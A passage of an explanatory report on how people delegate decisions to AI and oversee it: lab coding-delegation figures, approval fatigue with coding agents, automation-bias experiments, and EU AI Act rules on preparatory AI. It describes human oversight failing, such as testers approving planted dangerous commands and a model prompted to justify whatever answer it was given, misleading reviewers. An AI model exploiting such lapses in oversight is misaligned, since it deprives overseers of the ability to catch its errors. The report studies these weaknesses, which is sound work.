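Finally, someone reads the change and decides whether it should go into the code the clinic runs. This approval is also a judgment, and it is the main point at which a person can stop an AI system's mistake.

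In a talk published by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), Benoit Schillings of Google DeepMind said programmers can no longer look at a function written by a model and think "I can do that better." He also said models still need to improve a lot on large codebases, such as the 35 million lines that a new employee might have to change.

*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a partial handover. Google's model spent 11 hours unsupervised, searching about 205,000 lines of code for slow spots. Engineers then reviewed the results, accepting two changes and rejecting four. One slow step now takes about 40% less time in long sessions. The code came with nearly 17,000 automated tests, but people still decided what to accept. A test can show that a change makes a program faster, but not whether the extra speed justifies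 code that is harder to maintain.

### What the laboratories' figures count

AI companies have published several figures for how much work their own engineers hand over. The figures sound alike but count different things.

| Company and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, spring 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90% | Code contributions that Claude wrote |
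| Anthropic, August 2026 | About 26% | AI research and development work that Claude led |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | About 88% | Code changes that needed a human to steer or contribute |

The first two rows measure how much code AI writes. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by fall 2025, and that developers review the code. Anthropic gave its figure in a securities filing, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). These percentages probably depend a good deal on what a company counts as code. When Anthropic published the essay *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, The Next Web reported 80% in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder reported over 90%.

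Who wrote a piece of work is also a poor guide to who exercised judgment. When an engineer settles every detail of a design and has Claude type it up, Claude writes everything without making any of the important decisions.

The 26% figure, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, comes closer to measuring who decides. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, mostly from July 2026, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude model then graded AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. It led under 1% of the work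 in February and about 26% in August, and did none of it fully autonomously.

Grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large rise, but the estimate depends on Claude reading written records, which may leave out decisions that researchers made in conversation. "Supervises" can also mean anything from careful reading to a glance. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look, and roughly 50 of them go on to human reviewers.

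Google DeepMind's 88% is compatible with Anthropic's 90%, though the two figures seem to point in opposite directions. If an engineer tells an agent what to build, corrects it once and accepts the result, AI wrote the code and a human steered the change, so the same company could report both figures in the same month. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but humans remain involved, and Decrypt gives the 88% figure in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The remaining 12% of changes, which apparently needed no steering, may be more telling.

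Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR, an evaluation organization, had unusually good access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

More code doesn't mean proportionally more research either. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before, but others at METR disagree. Kwa also discloses that Claude checked the math and no second person did.

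### How supervision changes with experience

In December 2025, Anthropic published a study of its own engineers and researchers, who used Claude most often to fix errors in code and to learn how existing code worked. They tended to hand over tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring, and to keep high-level design for themselves. Most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

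Engineers were already using AI to diagnose errors in code, which takes judgment, as well as to learn how code works, which is retrieval. Doctors have been much slower to use AI for diagnosis than for summarizing research. One likely reason for the difference is that a programmer can apply a fix and run the program to see whether the error is gone.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default. In the logs from the study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble.

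That may be right, but the interruptions are weaker evidence of watching than they seem. Experienced users may give the agent longer jobs, and a longer turn offers more chances to interrupt. In a later study, the agent took about 12 actions per prompt for people whom a classifier rated as experts in their task, and about five for novices. If long-time users differ from new users in the same way, they may interrupt no more often per action. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from people who dislike the agent, since they tend to stop using it.

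The longest stretches of unattended work grew too. The top 0.1% of turns lasted under 25 minutes in early October 2025 and over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was steady even when new models came out, which suggests that habit and growing trust mattered as well as better models. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

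The later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looks directly at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and when the work was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

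Unlike a doctor who uses AI only to look things up, programmers let it make thousands of small choices about how to do the work. They keep most of the large choices about what the work should be, and this seems to help. Sessions with a user who understood the task at least moderately well ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. A background in software made much less difference.

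The 70% figure may overstate how much people decide. In the earlier study, Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops. A programmer who picks one of three designs makes a planning decision, but only among the options Claude chose to offer.

Human judgment looks weakest when people are asked to approve an AI's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to run a command. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high rate would be reasonable. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of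 the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so engineers might be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also had a reason to make manual approval look bad, because it published these results to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check. Even so, a drop from 17% to 5% within one session is what one would expect if people stop reading after a while.

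Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude proposed for approval. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and concerns what the programmer wants, whereas a permission request may be the sixtieth of the day and contain a command that takes effort to understand.

Agents also produce far more output than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even outside technical jobs, reading everything their agents produced would have taken employees half the work week. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers began to put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise.

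### Why developers use AI more and trust it less

Surveys of developers give a very different impression from the logs. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of them each year. The share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 70% in 2023 to 76% in 2024 and 84% in 2025. The share who trusted the accuracy of the output was 42% in 2023 and 43% in 2024, then fell to 33% in 2025, when 46% distrusted it.

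The two trends are compatible when errors are quick to find. Suppose a tool writes a working function seven times in ten and saves the programmer 20 minutes each time. The other three times, a test exposes the mistake and she loses five minutes. Over ten functions she saves 140 minutes and loses 15, so she should keep using the tool even though she is right not to trust it. If each mistake instead took two hours to find, she would lose 360 minutes and should stop. The most common complaint in the 2025 survey was about answers that were almost right, and errors in those answers take the longest to find.

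Some of the fall in trust may also come from a change in who answers the surveys. As AI tools spread, they reach developers who are more reluctant to use them, which lowers the average even if nobody changes their mind. Some developers use AI because their employer expects it. People also give better tools harder jobs, so they keep seeing failures.

The distrust was fairly reasonable at the time. Anthropic judged in *When AI builds itself* (quoted in BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*) that Claude's code was somewhat worse than its engineers' code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. A 2025 survey therefore can't show what developers think of the agents they have now. A single question about accuracy can't show selective trust either, because a developer who trusts AI to write functions but distrusts its designs has to give one answer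 for both. As with the scientists who described their use of Claude, people's reports and the logs may differ partly because they measure different things.

### Whether the line moves, stays or survives only in words

One account of these changes is that people keep whatever AI still does badly. On this view, programmers stopped writing functions when models got good at it, and will stop choosing designs when models get good at that. Models are getting better at such choices. Anthropic took research sessions in which a researcher had made a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to just before that point, and tested whether it could pick a better next step. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time by April 2026. Because the researcher had gone wrong in every session, the result doesn't show that Claude chooses better than researchers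 in general. BeInCrypto also reports Anthropic's caution that Claude had not yet shown it could choose which problems matter most.

A second account is that people won't hand over decisions they can't test, however good the model is. Anthropic leans toward this view in the notes to its study of agent autonomy. It points out that software is unusually easy to test and review, and that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an output can take as much expertise as producing it. On this view, programmers have handed over decisions faster than doctors because they can test the results, and better models alone won't lead doctors to hand over as much.

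The two accounts are hard to separate because design is both harder than writing a function and harder to test. On Anthropic's public interface, some human involvement was visible in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. If people simply kept the hard work, their involvement should rise with complexity. The complex tasks included writing a compiler, which translates code into instructions that a computer can run, and finding unknown security flaws. Both are very difficult, but it is easy to test whether a compiler translates a program correctly or an attack gets in. People seem willing to hand over hard work when they can easily check the result. This is only one comparison, though, and Anthropic offers simpler explanations, such as that nobody can approve every step of a long job.

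The third account is that people keep saying they make the decisions after they have stopped making them. The permission requests are the clearest case, since a person formally approved each command and most of the testers approved a dangerous one. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on a broader study of about 250,000 conversations, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks to Claude. Benzinga says this challenges the idea that users keep important decisions for themselves. But a task can have serious consequences without involving much judgment, as when someone asks Claude to fix a payment system and the tests show exactly what is broken.

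The second account seems to explain most of what programmers have handed over so far. It explains why they gave away debugging early but still argue with plans, and why they use tools they don't trust. The third fits approval better, because reading a command takes effort and skipping it usually does no harm. The first may turn out to be right about design, but there is little evidence. The 70% share of planning decisions is an average over seven months, so it can't show whether people gave up more of the planning as models improved.

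The first two accounts differ on decisions that models learn to make well but nobody can quickly test, such as how to store a clinic's records for the next ten years. If programmers start accepting AI's answers to such questions as models improve, difficulty determines which decisions they hand over. If they keep these decisions while handing over ever harder work that comes with good tests, testability does. A company could also add thorough tests to half its projects, keep the model the same, and record which decisions its engineers then hand over.

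To test the third account, researchers could ask engineers which decisions they made themselves and compare the answers with logs of the same sessions. They could also mix flawed plans in with good ones, as the vendor did with dangerous commands. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, but nobody has shown that the rejected plans are the flawed ones.

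## Experiments that automate the evidence or the decision

Programmers choose which decisions to hand over to AI, and we can't tell from logs of their work whether they choose well. In an experiment, researchers can choose which part of a task the machine does, make it make mistakes on purpose, and measure how people cope.

### Pilots who learned where the ice was, or what to do about it

Ice can stall an aircraft's wing or its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. The two stalls need nearly opposite responses, so confusing them makes things worse. A pilot usually recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling back on the controls and raising the flaps.

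*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a project to build an automatic aid for pilots in icing. In the project's survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. That works poorly at night and not at all for parts of the aircraft the pilot can't see, such as the tailplane. An aid could therefore be useful, but a pilot would have trouble checking it.

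Sarter and Schroeder's *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001) reports the project's experiment on what such an aid should display. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had none. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a "status display" that showed where the ice was, and nine had a "command display" that recommended a response. Both displays were right 70% of the time.

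Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without an aid when the information was right, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information hurt performance most when it came from the command display or when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

The status display did more than find information, so this result gives less support than it seems to for taking information from a machine and making the decision oneself. The display diagnosed where the ice was from the way the aircraft behaved, which is already a judgment. The pilot only chose the response, which almost follows from the diagnosis. A doctor who accepts an AI system's diagnosis and then picks the treatment is in much the same position, and the pilots' results suggest that a wrong diagnosis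 alone can leave a person worse off than no help at all.

It is less clear why the status display did less harm. Pilots who had to work out a response from "ice on the tail" had an extra moment to notice that something didn't fit. They could also compare the display with the shaking of the airframe or the controls, which the simulator reproduced as in real icing. With only nine pilots in each group, the size of the difference can't be estimated with much precision.

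An aid that is right 70% of the time still improves the average result unless a wrong answer does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Bragg and colleagues think a command display may even be preferable when a pilot has to react at once, as in a stall. They think a status display suits situations where the pilot has more time or where a wrong action would have severe consequences.

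Pilots also do better when they know which answers to doubt. In a follow-up, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with an icing aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated indication of the system's confidence. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. Showing the system's confidence helps only if it rises and falls with the system's accuracy.

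### What people lose when the automation fails

The pilot experiment was one of 18 studies in a 2014 meta-analysis on what happens as machines take over more of a task. The degree of automation (DOA) rises when a machine does more of one stage of a task or moves on to a later stage, for example from analyzing information to selecting an action. The meta-analysis found that more automation improves performance while the machine works and harms it when the machine fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), their reply to critics, defends the meta-analysis.

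The studies measured performance in different ways, so the team ranked the conditions within each study and correlated performance with the degree of automation. A correlation of 1 means performance always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell. The average correlation was 0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand.

Six of the studies compared automation that only supplied or analyzed information with automation that also selected an action. The correlations were stronger in these studies, at 0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 is the most striking support for leaving decisions to people, but only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. The correlations also use ranks, so they show how consistently performance fell, not how far.

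A breakdown also differs from bad advice in that people know they have to take over when a machine stops. The danger is that they are out of practice or have lost track of events. A chatbot that recommends the wrong drug gives no sign that anyone needs to step in. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, which means not knowing what is going on in the system. The evidence on situation awareness is much weaker than the −0.90 suggests. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 studies that measured it, didn't change in four and improved in two.

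Most participants in the 18 studies were students, and only three studies used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore tested the effect on licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out procedures with the help of a computerized system that automated the work to varying degrees. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, and they didn't handle failures any worse. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to places like a control room.

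Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The failures in the experiment happened in the plant, where a valve didn't close, while the procedure system kept working. The situation awareness test measured whether operators knew which measurements mattered, and they could know that without knowing whether a particular valve was open. The operators' own ratings suggested that they did feel less involved with more automation. There may have been too few crews to detect a difference. The study also didn't measure how the crews performed when everything was working.

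The objection about the valve matters most for AI advice. An operator with a reliable assistant may well notice a broken valve sooner, but that doesn't show whether the operator would notice a mistake by the assistant. Wickens and colleagues, who are defending their own work, concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they leave open whether the effect applies there. The icing experiment is better evidence on bad advice because it tested commercial pilots with an aid that made mistakes.

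### Checking an AI system's answers against a source

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, tested what people need to see to catch an AI system's errors. The task resembled the one a researcher faces when checking a table that a tool has filled in from a stack of papers. A language model extracted five details from each of three news articles about protecting threatened animals: where the study took place, which digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, what the researchers found and what they recommended. Participants then marked each of the 15 answers as correct or incorrect.

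The model's own answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones and mixed these in until about 30% of the answers were wrong. One article described how Scottish conservationists protected the capercaillie, a large grouse, by feeding the animals that eat its eggs. The correct answer gave the drop in nest predation, from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer gave a 35% rise in breeding success, which sounds just as likely to anyone who hasn't read the article.

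The researchers randomly assigned 162 US adults to three groups of 54. The first group could search and read the whole article. The second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. The third saw an AI-written explanation. The second and third groups could not open the full article.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
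| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Explanations cut the time almost in half, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But overall accuracy combines two skills, accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, and a group can do well on one while doing badly on the other. For example, when 70% of the answers are correct, someone who accepts every answer without reading it scores 70%.

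The acceptance and accuracy figures are enough to work out how many wrong answers the explanation group accepted. Per 100 answers, 70 correct and 30 wrong, the group accepted 86.5 and judged 80.8 accurately, counting both the correct answers it accepted and the wrong ones it rejected. If it accepted *w* wrong answers, it accepted 86.5 − *w* correct ones and rejected 30 − *w* wrong ones, which makes 116.5 − 2*w* accurate judgments. Setting this equal to 80.8 gives a *w* of about 18, so the group accepted about 18 of the 30 wrong answers and rejected about 12.

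The same calculation shows that the group with the whole article accepted about eight wrong answers and the group with passages about six. Most of the passage group's mistakes were rejections of correct answers. It rejected 11, while the explanation group rejected only one, which is why the totals look so similar. The difference matters to someone building a medical dataset, because rejecting a correct answer leads to a second look, while accepting a wrong one puts an error in the data.

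The calculation assumes that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, which was only the average. But Irons and colleagues also compared the groups directly on the wrong answers, and people with explanations caught significantly fewer of them than people in either other group.

People with explanations didn't notice that they were doing worse, and were as confident in their judgments as the other groups. They trusted the explanations no more than the others trusted the article or the passages, but they put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, although it was no more accurate for them than for anyone else. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accept more answers may conclude that the AI is usually right, check it less carefully, and then accept even more answers.

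For short facts, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, people with explanations accepted many more answers and were significantly less accurate than people with the whole article. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, explanations are most misleading for the answers that take the most work to check.

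Irons and colleagues interpret their results in line with older research on automation. In their view, passages help a person gather evidence, while an explanation also recommends a verdict, and people who are given a verdict look less hard at the evidence themselves. Two features of the experiment make this interpretation less certain.

Participants in the explanation group thought they were getting an independent check, because the researchers told them that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, the researchers had asked the same model that wrote the answers to justify them. Its instructions were mostly to argue for whatever answer it was given, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. Trusting an independent check would have been fairly reasonable, so some of the over-reliance may come from the misleading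 description.

The explanation group received a verdict and lost the original text at the same time, so the experiment can't show whether people would have missed as many errors with an explanation next to the relevant passages. Many commercial tools offer both, and Irons and colleagues suggest testing such combinations.

The participants were also members of the public rather than experts. They earned about $12 an hour for a 17-minute task, and nothing depended on the quality of the data. A professional who knows the subject might recognize a wrong answer without help, and one whose name is on the work has more reason to check it. But expertise doesn't remove the problem, since doctors trained to evaluate AI output still did worse when researchers planted errors in its recommendations.

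### Reasoning that makes people underuse what they know

Professionals often argue that they should keep making the decision because they have information the AI lacks, such as what a doctor learns from meeting a patient or a manager from meeting a job candidate. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether people use such knowledge when an AI system shows its reasoning.

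The researchers asked 752 people recruited online to play hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave the most weight to personality fit determined who should be hired. Participants saw ten past decisions so that they could work out the pattern. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI had only the education and experience ratings. In the next 20, participants also had the personality fit rating, and the researchers told them that the AI still didn't.

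In every round, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned money for each correct one. Some saw only the recommendation, while others first saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra human information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
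| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

In all three groups, people agreed with the AI less often once they had information that it lacked, and their decisions improved a great deal. But those who saw the AI's reasoning kept its answer more often, and gained two to three points less from the extra information. The length of the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that people responded more to the presence of an argument than to its content.

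"Crowds out" is therefore a strong term for a fairly small loss, and some of it may not be a loss at all. The reasoning slightly improved decisions in the first 20 rounds, when the AI knew as much as the participants, so those groups started from a higher level and had less room to improve. The difference in agreement during the last 20 rounds is better evidence, because everyone knew by then that the AI was missing the most important fact.

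The experiment also gives people reason to expect less from forming an opinion first. Participants always committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, as the radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study did, but the AI's reasoning still swayed them. The task was artificial: a formula determined the right answer, and participants got no feedback between rounds. Chen, Gao and Liang think experts could be better at resisting such reasoning because they are more confident, or worse at it if the reasoning uses the authoritative language of their field.

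### Summaries that arrive before the evidence

A summary can influence a decision without recommending anything. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether it matters if people read Amazon's AI summary of customer reviews before or after the reviews themselves. They asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and once more after reading the other.

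The researchers wrote a positive and a negative version of each real summary, and both versions discussed the same features. For example, customers praised the camera's picture quality in one version and complained about it in the other. The reviews were real, but each set was either all favorable or all unfavorable, so the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

Summaries moved people's opinions much more when people read them before the reviews. On a five-point scale, a summary shifted attitudes toward its position by about 0.9 points when read first and about 0.4 points when read afterward. Reviews had about the same influence in either order. When the summary and reviews conflicted, people moved further toward the reviews, so reading the underlying material could undo much of a misleading first impression.

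That is encouraging for a professional who reads the sources after the summary. But in the experiment the reviews were already on the screen, and in ordinary use people have to decide to look for them. Someone who reads only the summary misses the reviews that would correct their first impression.

Participants were also poor at telling what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. The reverse happened in only about 5%. Helpfulness and influence aren't quite the same, since a review can help by confirming what someone already thinks.

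The study shows that summaries sway people's opinions, but not that they lead people into error, because there is no correct opinion about a dog leash. The all-positive and all-negative summaries were also more extreme than most real ones. A doctor reading about a drug has more knowledge to help resist a summary's influence than a shopper reading about a camera. But the doctor also has more reason to read the summary first, because the alternative may be reading a dozen papers.

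### How much protection the final decision gives

Automating the evidence and leaving the decision to people also gives them something to do. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) tested a system in which a computer located and identified a target while a pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with this system than with a fully automatic one. The result supports keeping people involved, but because the comparison was with full automation, it doesn't show that giving people evidence is better than giving them a recommendation. Identifying a target is also a judgment, and if the computer gets it wrong, a pilot who controls the release can still fire at the wrong target.

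Evidence that doesn't depend on the machine's conclusion seems to protect people. The icing pilots could feel the aircraft shake, the hiring managers knew about personality fit, and the people with passages could compare an answer with the original words. These experiments therefore give reasonable support for asking AI for passages, measurements and sources before asking what it concludes. They give much less support for accepting its summary or diagnosis and making only the final decision without it.

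These experiments also leave the search almost untested. Irons and colleagues asked whether a stated answer was right, not whether the AI had overlooked something. Their passages came from short articles that contained all the answers. They cite earlier work in which people who relied on retrieved passages worked faster but missed more of the key information.

The error rates were also unusually high. The icing aid and the extracted answers were both wrong about 30% of the time, and people may behave differently with a system that rarely fails. Suppose only 5% of the answers in Irons and colleagues' experiment had been wrong, and each group had accepted correct answers and caught wrong ones at the same rates as before. The explanation group would have scored about 95% overall, the group with the whole article 90%, and the group with passages 84%. An organization that scored its reviewers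 on overall accuracy would conclude that explanations worked best, even though the explanation group would have accepted three in five of the wrong answers.

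## Laws and court policies that let AI research but not decide

Lawmakers and courts have begun to write rules that separate finding information from making judgments. Doctors and programmers can leave that boundary vague, but people writing rules have to decide which side each tool falls on. The most detailed attempt is the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems but exempts some that only prepare material for a person to assess.

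### What the EU counts as preparation

Companies must show that a high-risk AI system is accurate, that its risks have been dealt with, and that people can oversee it before they may sell it in the EU. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, border control and the courts.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four ways to qualify. A system can perform "a narrow procedural task", such as spotting duplicate documents, or "a preparatory task" before an assessment, such as indexing or searching files. It can also improve work a person has already finished, or detect where someone's decisions depart from an earlier pattern. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using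 personal data to evaluate or predict things like a person's reliability or performance at work.

The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets these conditions. Suppose an official is deciding a claim for public benefits. A tool that points her to the relevant laws and internal guidelines performs a preparatory task, because it doesn't evaluate her case. A tool that recommends refusing the claim doesn't qualify, even if she makes the final decision.

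The Commission also counts some kinds of sorting as judgment. A system may file visa documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates. It is no longer performing only a narrow procedural task if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", scores them or hides any of them. Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues heard a similar worry from the legal participant, who said an algorithm might rank an important page as irrelevant. But the distinction will be hard to apply, because nearly every search tool puts some results ahead of others and many people read only the first few.

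A company can't qualify for the exemption just by requiring a person to approve the output. That restriction seems wise, given how many of the testers hired for Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. A company also can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts. The draft describes a tool that extracts facts from claims, finds similar past decisions and suggests text for the judgment. Fact extraction alone could be exempt, but the Commission would assess the three functions together and classify the whole tool as high-risk.

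The weak point is that the company is the first to assess its own product. It has to document its reasoning and register the system, and the authorities can ask for the documents. But a company that wants to avoid the requirements has an obvious reason to describe its product as preparatory.

### When legal research is high-risk

For courts, Annex III appears to work the opposite way. It covers AI meant to help courts with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and with applying that law to a case. According to the draft guidelines, helping with either activity is enough for a system to be covered. Taken literally, this makes research itself high-risk, although it is among the tasks professionals hand over to AI most readily.

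The draft narrows the category a good deal. The Commission says it does not cover "the mere retrieval of information", so a tool that finds case law by keyword stays outside. A tool is likely to fall inside once it interprets what it finds or draws legal conclusions from it. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives examples, including these:

| What the court's AI system does | Draft classification |
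|---|---|
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Outside the category |
| Builds a timeline of events from the evidence | Outside the category |
| Summarizes published decisions and search results in a public database | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists facts the draft doesn't address | Exempt, as an improvement to finished human work |
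| Chooses precedents by analyzing the facts of a case | High-risk |
| Drafts a judgment | High-risk |

Suppose a judge has to decide how much maintenance a divorced father should pay. Under the EU AI Act, a tool that can only look up decisions on family maintenance is a search engine, but one that can take the case file and identify which precedents matter is high-risk. A chatbot can do both, but the Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, so a general chatbot not designed or sold for courts may fall outside the high-risk category regardless of how a judge uses it.

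The timeline is the hardest example to defend. The Commission says a system that builds one organizes the evidence without evaluating it. But witnesses often disagree about when something happened, so the system has to pick one date, show both or leave the event out. A judge who works from the timeline may never learn of a meeting it omits.

Summaries raise a similar problem. The draft exempts summaries of published decisions in a public database, but under it a tool that identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarizes the text is likely to be high-risk. The difference seems to be whether the tool interprets the law for a particular case. But the *Farris* brief misstated a published decision, *Washington*, and a general summary could contain the same mistake.

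The rule for courts does not cover lawyers' tools, even when a law firm uses AI to choose precedents based on a client's facts. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) questions whether use by lawyers and citizens poses less risk to society than use by courts. It arguably does, because an opponent and a judge can both challenge a lawyer's brief, whereas a judge's ruling binds people. But leaving these tools out means that courts deal with invented citations mainly by punishing people after they file them.

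The examples could still change. The draft isn't binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's May newsletter issue, *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

### What the EU asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for unexpected behavior and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or override the output and stop the system.

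The article also requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system provides "information or recommendations" for human decisions. Lawmakers were right to include information, but awareness is weak protection. It didn't keep the students in Skitka's experiment or the trained doctors in Pakistan from being misled. The power to override also helps only someone who has noticed a mistake, and it is hard to notice that a system has left out the best precedent.

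The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The requirement at least specifies what people must check, which the general rule leaves largely to the company and its customer.

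Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so its oversight requirements do not apply to a tool that qualifies for the exemption for preparatory work. The Act's introductory text justifies the exemption on the grounds that such a tool's output has very little potential to affect the later assessment. That is probably true of converting scans into text, but much less true of searching, which the same passage also gives as an example, because a search that misses the decisive document can change the result.

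The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules will now apply to the uses in Annex III, including those in courts, from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards for meeting them weren't ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

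### Where courts draw the line for their own judges

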